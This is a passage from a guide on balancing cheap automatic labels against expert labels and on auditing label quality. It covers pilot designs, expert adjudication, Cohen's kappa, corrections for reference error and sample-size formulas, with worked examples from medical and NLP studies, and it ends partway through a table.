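Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between good labels, assumed to cost $1 each, and weak ones, assumed to cost $0.10. They trained Llama-3 8B first on weak labels from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and then on good labels. All the tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct.

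The best use of the money depended on the budget. Averaged over five tasks, there were three regimes:

- Up to $64, the team should buy only weak labels, because it can't afford enough of either kind to finish training, and weak ones give more improvement per dollar.
- From $256 to $512, it should buy both. There are enough weak labels to teach the model nearly everything it can learn from them, after which a dollar does more good when it buys a good label.
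- From $1,024, it should buy only good labels.

A finer breakdown for three of the tasks shows how the best mix changes:

| Budget | Accuracy at the best mix | Share of labels that are weak | Approximate share of money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 50% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The boundaries are approximate, since at $1,025 the best mix on these three tasks still included some weak labels. The boundaries also depend on the quality of the weak labels. When a larger model produced the weak labels, using them alone worked better and mixing helped less.

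The $0.10 price of a weak label is an assumption. Before the small model produced any weak labels, it had trained on 8,000 correct labels for each task, which at $1 each would cost more than any budget in the table. Many teams can now use a language model to label a short text for a tenth of a cent without any training, while an expert label may cost $5. At those prices a team can afford as many weak labels as it likes and only has to decide how many expert labels to add. Mallen and Belrose report that their qualitative results didn't change much with the price of weak labels.

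Their scaling experiment used yes-or-no questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Llama-3 8B didn't reliably reach high accuracy even with 256 or 1,024 good labels, but Llama-3 70B did nearly as well as it could. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten good labels, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. This suggests that larger models need fewer good labels, probably because they already know most of the answers and only have to learn what the task is. The GPT-4o-mini result is weaker evidence, since OpenAI's training may have made such questions unusually easy for it. The pattern may also not hold for tasks the model doesn't already understand.

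### A medical example

In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) compared expert labels, automatic labels and both for training a model to extract findings from X-ray reports. They wanted to improve on the CheXpert labeller, which does this with a set of rules. They had 190,460 reports labelled by those rules and 1,000 that two radiologists had labelled to test the rules. Of the 1,000, they used 750 for training and 250 to decide when to stop training. The model was BERT, an early language model, which they fine-tuned and then tested on 687 reports from another institution.

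They scored each labeller by F1, which combines precision and recall. For each of the 14 observations, they calculated F1 separately for positive, negative and uncertain labels and averaged the three, giving more weight to the more common labels. They then averaged these averages over the observations.

| Labeller | F1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, expert labels only | 0.705 | 0.680 to 0.725 |
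| CheXpert rules | 0.743 | 0.719 to 0.764 |
| BERT, rule-made labels only | 0.755 | 0.731 to 0.774 |
| BERT, rule-made then expert labels | 0.775 | 0.753 to 0.795 |
| CheXbert, the final model | 0.798 | 0.775 to 0.816 |
| A radiologist | 0.805 | 0.784 to 0.823 |

The model that trained only on rule-made labels did slightly better than the rules, though the intervals overlap. Unlike the rules, it recognised "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain and read "cariomegaly" as a misspelling of "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). It also learned some of the rules' mistakes. For example, both the model and the rules marked the heart as enlarged in a report that said it was "slightly larger but still within normal range". The final model, which had also trained on expert labels, labelled this report correctly.

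The final model uses both kinds of label and two other improvements. It started from a version of BERT pretrained on medical text, and the researchers doubled the expert-labelled set by translating the reports into German and back. With those improvements, a model trained on expert labels alone scored 0.770, and adding the rule-made labels raised the score by 0.028. With plain BERT, adding them raised it by 0.070. The rule-made labels therefore helped less when the starting model and the use of the expert labels were better.

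CheXbert also shows why a team shouldn't judge a model on the data used to build it. The model trained on rule-made labels scored 0.977 against the rules on reports it hadn't seen, but 0.755 against a radiologist. The plain BERT model trained on both kinds of label scored 0.904 on the 250 reports used to decide when to stop training, and 0.775 on the test reports. Part of that drop probably comes from using the 250 reports to choose the best version, and part from moving to another institution, but the two effects can't be separated in this experiment.

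### Newer models and labels from language models

*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) compares expert labels with a language model's labels for whether a tweet contains concrete information about a cyber threat. The researchers set aside 400 expert-labelled tweets for testing, which left 1,497 for training. Llama-3.3-70B labelled another 11,451 tweets, which would cost about 45 cents at the price the paper gives.

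Four small language models, pretrained on security text, were then trained on each set of labels. Their F1 was between 0.935 and 0.954 with expert labels and between 0.924 and 0.933 with Llama's. With equal numbers of labels, expert labels gave scores about three points higher. Training on all the labels together beat training on expert labels alone for only one of the four models.

Llama's labels matched the experts' on 90% of a sample of 400 tweets. If its errors had been random, its 11,451 labels would have been as useful for training as about 7,300 perfect ones, and a model trained on them should have outperformed one trained on 1,497 expert labels. It didn't, so many of the errors were probably systematic. Mixing in the expert labels couldn't correct these errors, because they made up only 12% of the combined set. Training on the expert labels last, as in CheXbert, might have worked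 better, but Kurniawan and colleagues report results only for the mixture.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a paper on international accounting standards, trained a search model on either 1,616 human-labelled pairs or 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. The two sources were about equal. Human labels did better for regulations that had appeared in training and the models' labels did better for new ones, but all the confidence intervals overlap. The largest difference, 48% against 32%, comes from a test with only 25 new regulations, so it may amount to four regulations.

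Results on some of the BoxWRENCH tasks favour automatic labels more strongly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPool*, had language models write rules and kept the rules that did well on up to 500 expert labels. They then trained models on either the rules' labels or the expert labels alone. On Banking77, Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 of 0.724 with the rules' labels and 0.512 with the expert labels. On ChemProt, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.538 and 0.278 respectively.

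The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the rules, because the fine-tuning on expert labels in *EvoPool* may have worked badly. Qwen3-1.7B scored only 0.068 on Banking77 with the expert labels, whereas the older and smaller RoBERTa scored 0.53 with 250 labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With expert labels, the 8-billion-parameter model did much better than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. This fits the idea that larger models need fewer good labels, though the two models come from different families. None of these newer comparisons trained a model above 8 billion parameters, so the evidence for larger models comes mainly from the 2024 scaling experiment.

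### Running a pilot

A team should set aside the audit sample before anyone writes a rule or trains a model. The rules in *EvoPool* scored 0.872 on the Banking77 expert labels that had guided their selection, but 0.702 on the test set. On a medical task with many labels per text, the scores were 0.809 and 0.542. If the team had audited the rules on the labels used to select them, it would have accepted a much worse pipeline than it intended.

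Suppose a team can afford expert labels for 1,500 items. It draws 500 at random as the audit sample and keeps them away from everyone working on the pipeline. Experts then label 200 more for comparing training runs and 400 for training, and the team holds back the money for the last 400. The people who write the rules or prompts can work from the 400 training items, because the model can still train on them.

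The pilot consists of five training runs:

1. Automatic labels only.
2. Automatic labels, then 100 expert labels.
3. Automatic labels, then 200 expert labels.
4. Automatic labels, then all 400 expert labels.
5. The 400 expert labels only.

The second and third runs use subsets of the 400, so they need no extra labels. The team should repeat each run with a few random seeds, since results from small training sets vary. The comparison set has only 200 items, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points at 85% accuracy, so the team shouldn't read much into differences of one or two points.

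If the fifth run does as well as the fourth, the crossover point is at or below 400 labels, and the team can drop the pipeline and spend the remaining money on expert training labels. If the fourth is clearly better than both the third and the fifth, the team should keep the pipeline and buy more expert labels to train on. If the first four runs score about the same, extra expert labels aren't helping much, and the team can spend the money on improving the rules or save it.

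Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues (2023), in *Full or Weak annotations?*, developed a more formal version for outlining objects in images, including signs of disease in eye scans. The expensive labels are outlines and the cheap ones name what the image contains, so the cheap labels are less detailed but not necessarily wrong. The best mix of the two differed between datasets and could not be known in advance, so the method spends the budget in instalments. After each instalment, it trains models on different mixes of the existing labels, fits a statistical model of how performance depends on the mix, and uses that model to choose what to buy next. The results came close to those of the best fixed mix.

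A pilot on a small model can also guide the split for a larger one. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*) studied how to divide a budget between example answers for supervised fine-tuning and labels for reinforcement learning. On most tasks, more than half of the range of possible splits scored within 10% of the best. Their procedure tries five splits on the smallest model in a family, finds the range that scores within 5% or 10% of the best, and takes its midpoint. On larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split scored within 5% of the best in 94.3% of cases and within 10% in 97.1%.

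These tolerances are wide. If the best score is 80, a split that scores 72 is still within 10%. The procedure saves computing more than it saves labels, because trying all-of-one-kind and all-of-the-other at the full budget takes up to twice as many labels as the final run. If the scaling results hold for its task, a team should expect a small model to need more expert labels than a large one. It can use the small model to rule out bad mixes, then test the last two or three on the full-sized model before spending the held-back money.

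Once the team has chosen a mix and stopped changing the pipeline, it can use the audit sample to check the automatic labels against the experts' judgement. It can also test the trained model on the same 500 items, provided none of them were used in training.

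## Getting expert judgements that are sound enough to check against

If a reference label is wrong, an audit counts a correct automatic label as an error, and an automatic label with the same mistake as correct. The experts' mistakes therefore need to be rare compared with the error rate the team wants to measure.

### The procedure

1. Write definitions. For each label, the experts write down what qualifies, what doesn't and what to do with borderline items. This can take a long time. Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020), in *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*, describe how four neuroradiologists (radiologists who specialise in the brain and nervous system) spent over six months and read more than 1,000 reports to settle their categories and rules.
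2. Run a pilot. All the experts label the same 20 or so items, compare answers and revise the definitions. The items should come from the tuning set. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, learned from pilot rounds that two of their labels for X-ray reports, "negative" and "unmentioned", overlapped. A phrase such as "lungs are clear" rules out many conditions without naming them.
3. Hide the automatic label. Each expert sees the item and the definitions, but no automatic labels and no other expert's labels.
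4. Collect at least two independent labels for each item. This multiplies the cost of the audit, but a single label gives no sign of how often the experts are wrong.
5. Settle the disagreements, a step known as adjudication. The experts discuss each item on which they differ, or a third expert decides. The team should keep the first-round labels, because it will need them to estimate the experts' error rate.

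Ferreira and Rocha (2025), in *From Pre-labeling to Production*, followed much of this procedure for Brasil Participativo, a government website where citizens propose policies. A small language model had sorted about 10,000 proposals into 36 categories in an hour and a half, and the team used those labels for six months before checking them. The researchers then drew 200 proposals, spread across the categories, and gave three experts identical copies without the model's labels. They instructed the experts in writing to work alone, use no automated tools and mark any proposal that fitted no category or more than one.

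At least two experts chose the same category for 159 of the 200 proposals, and the model matched that choice for 80 of them, or 50.3%. The researchers had no step for settling the other 41 and left them out. The model's accuracy on all 200 could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 60.5%, depending on how it did on those 41. These labels look poor either way, but if a pipeline's accuracy were close to the minimum required, the missing proposals could decide whether it passed.

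### Why the experts shouldn't see the automatic label

Showing experts the automatic label and asking them to correct it may bias their judgements towards that label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers who tagged quotes from community discussions with themes. People who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of the labels. When the researchers scored the model against those labels, its measured performance rose significantly. The suggestions didn't save time. On the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though those with suggestions also had to rate them.

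The task was subjective and the workers were not experts, so a radiologist reading for fractures may be harder to sway. But hiding the labels takes almost no effort.

The team can still use the model to catch experts' oversights. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, annotators saw the model's output only after they had recorded their own first judgement. The model's output included some cases that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. A team that does this should also report agreement with the first judgements, because most changes made after seeing the model's label will be towards it.

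### How much expertise the task needs

Wood and colleagues tested whether cheaper doctors could replace neuroradiologists in labelling reports of brain scans. One was a neurologist and stroke physician with ten years' experience, whom the team trained for six months. The neurologist sorted reports into normal and abnormal with 92.7% accuracy but missed 23% of the abnormal ones. The researchers then trained one classifier on the neurologist's labels and another on a neuroradiologist's. When both were set to catch 90% of abnormal reports, the classifier trained on the neurologist's labels wrongly flagged 10.5% of normal reports, compared with 2.3% for the other.

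A third-year radiology trainee, who had the same six months of training, labelled 12 specific kinds of abnormality and found 64.4% of cases on average. In an audit against the trainee's labels, a perfect labeller would appear to have a precision of only about 64%, because the trainee would have missed the other 36% of the cases it correctly flagged.

These results come from one neurologist and one trainee, but *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography* (Teoh, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found a similar ordering for photographs of the back of the eye. Retinal specialists agreed most with the reference, followed by eye-doctor trainees, family doctors and medical students. The reference came from the specialists' own grades, which explains part of their lead.

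Experts also need to examine the right material. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental imaging, points out that an independent reference can still be inaccurate. When Wood and colleagues compared labels from radiology reports with the scans, the report labels identified 98.7% of abnormal scans but only 69% of haemorrhages. Usually the report didn't mention the missed finding, often because the radiologist had something more serious to describe. An audit against the reports would not detect those omissions.

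### Checking only the disagreements

Jiang and colleagues reduced the radiologist time needed to get clean labels for 13 conditions in chest X-ray reports. One radiologist had already labelled the reports. GPT-4o labelled them again, and a radiologist re-labelled only the conditions on which the two sets differed, without seeing the earlier labels. The team dropped any report with more than five mismatches, so the radiologist judged at most 5 of the 13 conditions in each remaining report. This saved at least 62% of the work on the 550 reports in the final set.

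If GPT-4o and the first radiologist made the same mistake, nobody looked at it again. Dropping the reports with the most mismatches also removed some of the hardest ones, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. They used the set for training. For the 100 reports on which they tested their system, three radiologists labelled every condition from scratch, took a majority vote and discussed the 32 unresolved labels.

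Labellers tend to make mistakes on the same items, which makes shared mistakes common enough to matter. If two labellers were each wrong 5% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of items. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three language models decide whether descriptions of grants to US universities were about research. All three contradicted the human reference on 3.8% of the sampled descriptions, compared with 0.2% if their errors had been independent.

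Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, measured the resulting bias in an eye-screening programme in Thailand. An algorithm and local graders both judged about 25,000 photographs, and a panel of specialists re-examined cases on which they disagreed. The panel also checked a random 5% of the cases on which they agreed, and upheld the shared grade 96.2% of the time. Assuming the same 3.8% error rate in the unchecked cases lowered the algorithm's estimated recall from 0.97 to 0.86 and the graders' from 0.73 to 0.61. The effect was large because only about one photograph in eight showed disease that needed referral, so a few shared misses per hundred photographs were a large share of the photographs with such disease.

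### What a small adjudicated set changed

The algorithm in the Thai study built on work by Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Measured against that consensus, each specialist alone found 74% to 82% of the cases that were moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and discussion identified the remaining 11.9%.

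Voting fails when the graders share a mistake. Dust on a lens, for example, can look like disease on every photograph from the same camera. Discussion also showed that some specialists had used a different definition of swelling at the centre of the retina from the one in the protocol. The researchers had to leave the specialists' independent grades for that condition out of their analysis, which a pilot round might have prevented.

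The team had 1.67 million training photographs with ordinary labels and adjudicated another 3,737, or 0.22% as many. It used the adjudicated photographs to choose settings such as image resolution, but did not train on them. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986.

Krause and colleagues credit the adjudicated set with much of this improvement, but they didn't isolate its effect. The new model also had more training data, larger images and a newer architecture, and they didn't test a version tuned on ordinary labels. The study gives better evidence that adjudicated labels make improvements easier to see. For mild or worse disease, raising the image resolution increased the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the researchers scored the model against the adjudicated consensus, but only slightly when they scored it against the majority vote. A team with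 only the majority vote might have decided that larger images weren't worth the extra computing.

### Cohen's kappa

The first-round labels show how consistent the experts are, but the percentage on which they agree can be misleading. If two experts each call 95% of pages off topic, they will agree on about 90% of pages even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

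The expected agreement is how often the experts would agree by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates. In each row below, two experts have labelled 100 reports and agree on 90:

| Both say "present" | Only one says "present" | Both say "absent" | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 (5 each) | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 10 (5 each) | 88 | 87% | 0.23 |
| 0 | 10 (5 each) | 90 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

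In the second row, each expert marks 7 reports as "present", so the expected agreement is 0.07² + 0.93², or 87%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can be negative even when agreement is high, as in the third row.

When a class is rare, kappa can be low even if most of the labels are right. In the second row, the 88 shared "absent" labels may all be right, but the experts agree on only 2 of the 12 reports that at least one of them labelled "present". That is a problem if the rare finding is the one that matters, so a team should look at the full table for each class as well as at kappa.

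A high kappa doesn't mean the labels are right either, because two people can miss the same things. The neurologist and the trainee who labelled brain scan reports had an average kappa of 0.64 across the 12 kinds of abnormality. That is above 0.6, which researchers commonly accept as substantial agreement, even though the trainee missed more than a third of the abnormalities. (With more than two raters, a version called Fleiss' kappa does the same job.)

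Kappa is most useful for spotting an expert who reads the definitions differently. In the Brazilian check, kappa was 0.81 between two of the experts, and 0.34 and 0.32 between each of them and the third. Kappa can't be used to work out who was right, but in a pilot these values would have given the team reason to go back to the definitions.

### Correcting for the experts' own mistakes

Suppose there are two possible labels. The labeller is right on a share a of the items, the expert is wrong on a share e, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the same algebra as for a classifier and its noisy training labels gives

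agreement = e + (1 − 2e) × a.

If each is wrong 5% of the time, they agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of the items. The audit then shows an error rate of 9.5%, almost twice the true one. Even a perfect labeller would appear to be wrong 5% of the time. Solving for a gives the correction:

a = (agreement − e) / (1 − 2e).

Here that is (0.905 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 95%. This formula is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which allows different error rates for the two classes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the estimator.

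First-round agreement between experts gives an estimate of their error rate, e. If two experts have the same error rate and make mistakes independently, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of the items. In the brain scan study, two neuroradiologists agreed on 94.9% of 3,000 reports, which makes e about 2.6%. Adjudication should lower this rate.

The correction is sensitive to e. With 90.5% agreement, the corrected accuracy is 92% if e is 2%, 98% if e is 8% and an impossible 103% if e is 12%. Dividing by 1 − 2e also widens the confidence interval, making it 2.5 times as wide when e is 30%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability in the general formula.

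It also fails when the experts' error rate differs between classes. Krause's retina specialists wrongly flagged about 1% of the photographs without referable disease but missed 18% to 26% of those with it, so no single e describes them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that even the general formula gives the wrong answer when errors are concentrated on particular items, such as high-risk content, and the team has estimated the error rates on a more convenient set of items.

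Shared mistakes are the most serious problem. If the expert and the labeller are each wrong on 5% of the items and half of those items are the same, they agree on 95%, which happens to be the labeller's true accuracy, but the correction raises it to 100%. If they are wrong on the same items, they agree on everything and the correction gives 106%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several correction methods in simulations, and all did poorly when the two sets of errors were correlated.

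Spending money on reducing e is therefore better than relying on the correction. A team can report the corrected figure next to the raw one, but it shouldn't accept a pipeline that passes only after correction.

### When experts reasonably disagree

Experts sometimes disagree without any of them making a mistake. Krause's specialists, for example, found that the standard definitions didn't make clear whether some eyes with many haemorrhages were moderate or severe cases. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* cites expert disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in interpreting satellite images.

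In Koomullil's study, three people read 651 grant descriptions using the same written rules and agreed on 77%. They settled the other 152 together. The estimated total of research grants varied by $3.93 billion depending on whose labels the calculation used, which was 2.7 times the sampling interval. Reading more descriptions would not have removed that difference.

Koomullil defines the true label as the one that three experts would give after reading independently and then resolving any disagreement together. This makes the audit repeatable, although a different panel might decide differently. The team can then repeat the audit against the labels each expert gave before the joint decision. If the pipeline passes against one expert and fails against another, whoever will use the model needs to settle the label definitions.

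The first-round labels also limit how often any labeller can agree with a single reader. With two possible answers, any split among three readers is two to one. A labeller that always matched the majority would agree with a randomly chosen reader on the 77% of descriptions where all three readers agreed, plus two-thirds of the other 23%, or 92% in total. No labeller could do better on this set, so a requirement of 95% agreement with a single reader could not be met. Adding an "unclear" label, as Jiang and colleagues did, avoids forcing a choice on items that don't have an answer.

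### Checking labels without a reliable benchmark

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, proposes a test for cases where human labels are too unreliable to check against. A language model labels a text, for example "negative" for a passage from a bank's annual report. It then writes 100 new passages from that label and a description of the topic, style and length. If the label captured something important about the original, the new passages should resemble it. The method measures this resemblance by comparing embeddings.

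The method sets a pass mark by replacing the original with passages the model wrote from the label and repeating the comparison many times. The original fails if its average similarity falls in the lowest 5% of those results. The bank passage averaged 0.623, and the pass mark was 0.620.

The model must also pass two preliminary tests by recovering the right label from its own passages at least 90% of the time and writing clearly different passages for different labels. These tests can show when labels are too fine. On a five-point sentiment scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its own "mostly negative" passages that label only 5% to 7% of the time for two of the texts.

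Hansen tried the method on 200 sentences of financial news. Where the human annotators had all agreed, 82% of the model's labels passed the test and 92% matched the human label. Where the annotators had often disagreed, the figures were 68% and 65%.

The main weakness is that the same model does both the labelling and the writing. Hansen points out that a model that swapped "positive" and "negative" in both tasks would pass every test, though she thinks this is very unlikely. A milder version seems more plausible. If the model uses "neutral" more narrowly than the experts do, it will do so in both tasks, and the test may not show the difference.

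The test also rejects some correct labels. For example, it failed the model's correct answer that an earnings call had discussed new technology. Models may refuse to write some kinds of text, such as hate speech, and would probably also refuse to write the weapons-related documents that a pretraining filter has to find. A team could use the method to discard a bad prompt or an overly detailed scale before paying experts, but the method can't measure how often the labels depart from the experts' definitions.

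## Drawing the audit sample and choosing its size

Experts can usually check a few hundred or a few thousand items, no matter how many the pipeline has labelled. A random sample of that size can describe millions of labels.

### Why the size of the dataset hardly matters

Suppose a labeller is right on 90% of its items and experts check 500 of them, drawn at random. Each draw has a 90% chance of picking a correct label, whether the dataset has a hundred thousand items or a hundred million. The accuracy in the sample will differ from the true accuracy by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

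standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of items checked. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin of error is 2.6 points either way. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula.

The dataset's size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of it, since checking every item would leave no sampling error. But checking a tenth of the dataset makes the standard error only about 5% smaller than the formula gives. *Determining Sample Size* (Israel, 1992), a guide for people who survey farmers, lists the sample size needed to estimate any percentage to within 5 points. It is 333 for a population of 2,000, 385 for 10,000 and 400 for anything above 100,000.

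All this depends on drawing the sample at random. Datasets often come sorted by source or date, so the first 500 rows may all be from one website. The team should number every item in the pipeline's final output, let a program pick the numbers, and save the random seed so that someone else can draw the same sample. If an item is illegible or hard to judge, the experts should record that instead of swapping it for an easier one, which would make the labeller seem more accurate than it is.

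### The sample-size formula

Solving the margin of error for n gives the number of items to check for a chosen margin, e:

n₀ = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e².

Israel credits this formula to the statistician Cochran. For a dataset of N items, the finite-population correction then reduces the number slightly:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N).

This table assumes that about 90% of the labels are right. The cost assumes that two experts label each item at $5 a label, as in the worked example on costs.

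| Margin of error | Items to check, very large dataset | Items to check, dataset of 10,000 | Cost for the very large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 138 | 136 | $1,380 |
| ±3 points | 384 | 370 | $3,840 |
| ±2 points | 864 | 796 | $8,640 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | 2,569 | $34,570 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. For a dataset of a million items, the finite-population correction removes only 12 of the 3,457 items in the last row, so most teams can ignore it.

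The team has to put a value for p into the formula before anyone has measured it. They can use the automatic labeller's accuracy on the tuning set, which is probably a little too high, or assume 50%, which gives the largest sample, 385 items for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

### Small samples

The simplest 95% confidence interval is the sample accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is calculated from the observed accuracy instead of the true one. It works badly when the sample is small or the accuracy is close to 100%. If experts find 47 of 50 labels correct, the interval runs from 87.4% to 100.6%. If they find all 50 correct, it runs from 100% to 100%, even though the labeller could still make errors on other items.

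The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is now the accuracy in the sample and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 47 correct out of 50 it runs from 83.8% to 97.9%. It extends further below the observed 94% than above it, because there is more room for the true accuracy to be lower. A rough version is easy to calculate by hand. Add two right answers and two wrong ones to the sample, and then use the simple formula. That gives 49 out of 54, and an interval from 83.0% to 98.5%.

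Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, calculated how often 95% intervals contain the true value with a sample of 20. The simple interval contained it 85.1% of the time on average, and almost never when the true share was very close to 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval contained it 95.3% of the time on average. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, warn that the usual textbook rules for when the simple interval is safe are unreliable, and recommend the Wilson interval as one of two good choices for small samples. The choice matters less with 500 items. At 90% accuracy, the Wilson interval is then 87.1% to 92.3% and the simple one 87.4% to 92.6%.

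### Samples without errors

If the experts find no errors in a sample of n labels, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 to surgeons whose operations had so far gone without a complication. The limit is the error rate at which a sample of n labels would have a 5% chance of containing no errors. Solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/n.

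An audit of 300 items without an error therefore puts the error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, which allows up to 10,000 wrong labels in a million. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 items without an error. The rule gives a one-sided limit, so the whole 5% risk is that the true rate is above it. The Wilson interval splits that risk between its two ends, so its upper end for 300 items is slightly higher, at 1.3%.

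An audit can also easily miss rare errors. If a labeller mishandles one item in 1,000, a random sample of 500 will contain no such item 61% of the time. The search for exploits in a verifier therefore has to be separate from the audit.

### A rare class in a million documents

Suppose a labeller flags 50,000 of a million documents as on topic. Experts check 300 flagged and 1,000 unflagged documents, each drawn at random from its group.

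| | Documents | Checked | On topic among those checked | Estimated on topic in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 300 | 270 | 45,000 |
| Not flagged | 950,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 4,750 |

The estimated precision is 270 / 300, or 90%, with a Wilson interval from 86% to 93%. Estimating recall requires scaling each count up to its whole group. The labeller found an estimated 45,000 of 49,750 on-topic documents, so recall is also about 90%.

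The recall estimate is far less certain because it depends on five documents, each of which represents 950. If the experts had found four, the estimate would be 92%, and with six it would be 89%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives an exact method for samples with very few errors. For 5 errors in 1,000 documents, it gives a range of 0.16% to 1.16%, or between 1,500 and 11,000 missed documents. Recall could therefore be between about 80% and 97%. Moving precision to either end of its interval changes recall by less than half a percentage point.

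Webber's preferred method combines the two sources of uncertainty. A program draws 40,000 plausible pairs of totals, one total for each group of documents, calculates the recall for each pair and reports the range covering the middle 95% of the results. In this example, that range is about 81% to 96%. In simulated searches for legal evidence, these intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, compared with 86% for intervals from the usual formula. When Webber recalculated the results of a 2009 competition in legal searching, the usual formula gave one team's recall an upper limit of 107%, although the team had missed several relevant documents.

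Small samples of unflagged documents tend to make recall look too high. With 100 checks instead of 1,000, the experts would find no on-topic documents 61% of the time, and the estimated recall would then be 100%. By the rule of three, the labeller could still have missed as many as 28,500 documents, which would make its recall 61%. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 checks in each group, the true recall was 25% and the estimates averaged 31%. He points out that people who evaluate their own search and report only the estimate have an incentive to check fewer documents.

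Checking more unflagged documents would narrow the range for recall. If the experts checked 4,000 and found 20 on topic, the range would be 86% to 94%, at an extra cost of $30,000. Webber found that giving 80% of the checks to unflagged documents produced an interval for recall reasonably close to the narrowest across labellers of different quality, though it leaves fewer checks for estimating precision. The example splits its checks in nearly the same way.

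For a rate this low, a margin of a fixed number of points is a poor guide to sample size. Measuring 0.5% to within one point takes only 191 documents, but the result would be useless because the margin is twice the rate. McGrath and Burke (2024) argue for defining the margin relative to the rate in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*. A margin of half the rate takes about 3,060 documents, and a margin of a fifth of the rate takes about 19,100, which would cost $191,000 for experts to label. Prediction-powered inference, which combines a few expert labels with many automatic ones, can sometimes give a narrower interval for less money.

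Expert mistakes also matter more here. An expert who wrongly marks one in 200 off-topic documents as on topic would report about five missed documents in every 1,000 checked, even if the labeller had missed none.

### Why checking only the flagged items can't measure recall

As with the pretraining filters, recall depends on the unflagged documents. The 270 correct flags out of 300 are consistent with a labeller that missed 500 on-topic documents (99% recall) or one that missed 45,000 (50% recall).

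Audits of flagged items are common because they take little effort and every check is informative. For *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to find performance measurements in the text of proposed software changes. It found at least one measurement in 878 changes. Three language models reviewed 88 of these and judged 77 to be correct, a precision of 87.5%. Peng and colleagues don't estimate recall because they did not check for measurements the program can't detect, such as those in screenshots or on linked pages.

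### Stratified samples and their weights

The million-document example uses a stratified sample, in which the team divides the dataset into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Any overall figure then has to weight each stratum by its share of the dataset:

overall accuracy = sum over all strata of (share of the dataset × accuracy in that stratum).

In the example, the labels are right for 90% of the flagged documents, which are 5% of the dataset, and for 99.5% of the rest. The overall accuracy is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.995, or 99.0%. The experts agreed with 1,265 of the 1,300 sampled labels, so the unweighted accuracy is 97.3%. Omitting the weights causes a larger error in recall. Of the 275 on-topic documents in the sample, 270 are flagged, so the unweighted recall is 98%, while the weighted recall is about 90%.

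Strata are also useful when a small part of the dataset needs a check of its own. Suppose a million documents come from three sources, and the experts check 200 from each:

| Source | Share of the dataset | Right labels among 200 checked | Contribution to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
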